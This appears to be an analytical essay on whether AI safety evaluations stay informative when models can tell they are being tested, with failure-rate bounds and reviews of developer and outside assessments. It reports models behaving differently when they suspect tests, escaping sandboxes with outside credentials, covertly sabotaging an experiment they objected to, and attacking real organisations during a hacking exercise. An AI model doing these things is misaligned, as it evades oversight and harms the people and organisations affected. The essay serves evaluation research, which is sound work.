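The subtraction assumes that harder items lower every model's accuracy by the same number of points, which is rarely true. Suppose that new questions lower a weak model's accuracy from 55% to 45%. If they reduce a strong model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor, its accuracy falls only from 97% to 95.6%. An evaluator who compared the 10-point drop with the 1.4-point drop might wrongly accuse the weak model's developer of training on the test. Comparing models with similar scores on the old test, as Zhang and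 colleagues did, reduces this problem.

Matching the difficulty of the two sets in advance makes *d* smaller. But people's results are only a rough guide to what models find hard. The timed GSM1k trial also had only 14 participants, too few to rule out that the new problems were about a tenth harder. For safety filters, the two sets also need the same share of harmless prompts.

Another option is to use only items written after the model's training data ends, which guarantees that it has not seen those exact items. It may still have seen similar ones, because writers borrow from older sets and language models reproduce familiar patterns. The new items may also cover newer topics, which adds a distribution shift. Like LAION-C's distortions, they are no longer new to later models that train on them.

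Deliberately training a model on test prompts, as in the HarmBench experiment, lets researchers control what it has seen. A cleaner version would train the model on a random half of the test and compare its results on both halves before and after. The random split would make the halves about equal in difficulty and style. Improvement on the unseen half would be real learning, and any extra improvement on the trained half would be memorisation. A third set in a different style would show how far the learning extends. The main weakness is that brief training on one benchmark may affect a model differently from a few copies scattered through a vast training set. Outsiders also cannot retrain most commercial models.

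Private test sets keep items out of training data for longer. But an evaluator who tests a commercial model has to send it the questions, and the developer could keep them. Zhang and colleagues thought this unlikely, but held back some problems in case. They also committed to publishing the whole set once models had mastered it, or by June 2025 at the latest. Outsiders cannot check a private set for mistakes until it is published. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified and dozens of faulty ones still remained, and few makers of private tests can afford even that much checking.

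## Models that can tell a safety test from real use

A language model that has never seen a test's questions may still recognise that somebody is testing it. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its safety score will overstate how safe it is in use. This is a distribution shift between test and use that the model may detect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, compares this change in behaviour to the Hawthorne effect, where people act differently because they know someone is watching.

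The problem has already affected published assessments. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

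### Results for Claude Mythos 5.2

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

Anthropic ran its own tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off, and Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often included suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

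Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it is being tested could explain its whole improvement over Mythos 5. If it were as willing as Mythos 5 to leave the sandbox but always held back when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect one in about 92% of scenarios to score 3.1%. AISI's 96% comes from different tests, but it shows that such a high rate is possible. Opus 5.5 did almost as well while voicing less suspicion, which is evidence against this explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested.

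*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a third figure for Mythos 5.2, from the model's system card. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator examined the model's internal signals, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

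The 96% and the 43% are compatible, because a model can consider a test possible without believing it is being tested, and can believe it is being tested without acting differently. Even the 43% doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

### What 1,000 clean tests can establish

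Suppose that a model passes *n* independent safety tests without a failure. The usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3%. Suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of them and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in real use. Then only the other 40 are informative, and the bound rises to about 7.5%.

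That second figure depends on an extreme assumption. An employee who wonders whether an odd email is a security drill may still treat it as real. Let *s* be the share of tests that raise suspicion, and let *r* be the model's failure rate under suspicion divided by its failure rate without it. The bound on the failure rate without suspicion is then roughly

$$p\lesssim\frac{3/n}{(1-s)+s\,r}$$

With 1,000 clean tests and suspicion in 96% of them, this gives:

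| Effect of suspicion | *r* | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents every failure | 0 | 7.5% |
| Prevents nine in ten | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| Prevents half | 0.5 | 0.58% |
| No effect | 1 | 0.30% |
| Doubles failures | 2 | 0.15% |

How often a model suspects a test matters only if suspicion changes its behaviour. But even modest suspicion can matter a great deal if *r* is close to zero and the failures are serious.

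The model may also treat real use as a possible test. If doing so prevented every failure and happened in half of comparable real tasks, the bound on its average failure rate in real use would be 3.75%, half of 7.5%.

All of these figures assume that the 40 unsuspicious tests are otherwise like the rest, and they may not be. They could be the mildest tests, with little opportunity or temptation to misbehave, in which case passing them would be weak evidence about behavior in more serious situations. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures rely on a similar assumption, that the test queries resemble later ones.

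### Measuring suspicion

Researchers usually look for signs that a model suspects a test in the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this can miss cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but warns that they were probably sometimes aware of it without writing it down. Automated searches also produce false alarms. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), researchers used language models to scan transcripts for signs of awareness, then checked the hits by hand. Every hit for a model outside the Claude family was either wrong or ambiguous.

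Some scales measure both whether a model suspects a test and whether that suspicion affects its behaviour. On the seven-point scale in *Value Leakage* (2026), level 6 means the model confidently recognises a test, and level 7 means this recognition also clearly shapes its behaviour. The average score can therefore rise because a model suspects more tests or because it acts on its suspicions more often.

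Researchers can instead examine a model's internal signals with probes, which are simple classifiers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does this for six models. For every model, the best probe separated test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Given one prompt of each kind, it would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes may have picked up differences in subject or style, so their success doesn't show that this information affects the models' behavior.

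*EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests this more directly by asking models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Its 413 test transcripts are mostly chats (315), while its 333 real-use transcripts include a larger share of agents at work (145). Labeling every chat a test and every agent transcript real would be right 62% of the time. Separate results for each category, which the benchmark supports, are therefore more informative than a single overall score.

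### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Studies that compare transcripts in which a model says it suspects a test with those in which it doesn't disagree about whether its behaviour differs. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites two 2026 studies that link voiced awareness of a test to more refusals and higher safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour.

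Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a blatantly harmful request may cause both suspicion and refusal. The wording of refusals can also affect how often a model is counted as suspecting a test. In Anthropic's audit, Claude Mythos Preview voiced awareness of being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

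Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, give a small example in which suspicion did not prevent bad behaviour. They placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion of a test (58%, 95% confidence interval 32% to 81%) and four of the eight where it did not (50%, interval 22% to 78%). These rates give an *r* of about 1.2. Lynch and colleagues call the split weak evidence either way, but find it striking that the model with by far the most covert sabotage was also the one that most often suspected a test.

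Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested avoid some of these problems. In steering, researchers keep the task the same but strengthen or weaken the internal signals associated with being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) in which steering changed how often models complied with harmful requests. Hua and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This is good evidence that steering can expose such a difference, but not that ordinary models have one.

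A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. When AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking abilities, the model had a simulated network to attack and a working internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

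In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for other developers' models.

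The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation may therefore not have caused the attacks. Experiments in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) support this. The report covers four other incidents in which Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

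Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, because it could reflect either the model's usual conduct or its suspicion.

### Realistic tests and samples of real use

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Lynch and colleagues gave Gemini a workspace with messages from coworkers, a code pipeline and a two-month history on the project. They chose their main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention a test. They accept that the model may still have recognized the test without saying so, and that a simulation never perfectly copies real use. Choosing runs this way is reasonable for showing that a failure can happen, but the chosen runs cannot be used to estimate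 how often it happens.

Developers have also had trouble keeping models from becoming more aware of tests during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming. The researchers first removed examples in which the model showed awareness of a test, but its awareness still rose during training.

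Evaluators can avoid the artificial setting by examining real use, but serious opportunities for misconduct are rare there, and reviewers miss some of the failures. Suppose a developer reviews 100,000 real conversations with a monitor that catches one failure in ten, and finds no failures. If every conversation is relevant, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%. If only one in 1,000 gives the model an opportunity to do serious harm, only 100 conversations are relevant, and the upper bound for those is about 30%.

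A review of transcripts can easily miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan for cyber incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training environments, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. The search found no further cases of similar severity. Monitors may also become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

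### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and the way Anthropic trained the current models, as well as its alignment tests. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. These lines of evidence support one another best if they can't all fail for the same reason, but experience with earlier models presumably also rests partly on tests that those models could have recognised.

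There are other reasons to think the tests remain informative. Mythos 5 left the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, so the test did detect misbehaviour in a recent and very capable model. Anthropic can also look for awareness of testing in a model's internal signals, not just in what it writes. And in the published constitution that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, *r* would be 1 and recognising a test would not distort the statistics. Estimates of behavioural change would help show whether it has, but they are missing.

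METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's case on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

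The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. The review also predates Mythos 5.2, so it can't settle how to interpret that model's 3.1%. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the newer model's misalignment risk is still low.

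METR's reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable, unless the evidence about their alignment improves. Anthropic has already raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low in the system card for Mythos 5.1, and it attributed the change to the cyber incidents.
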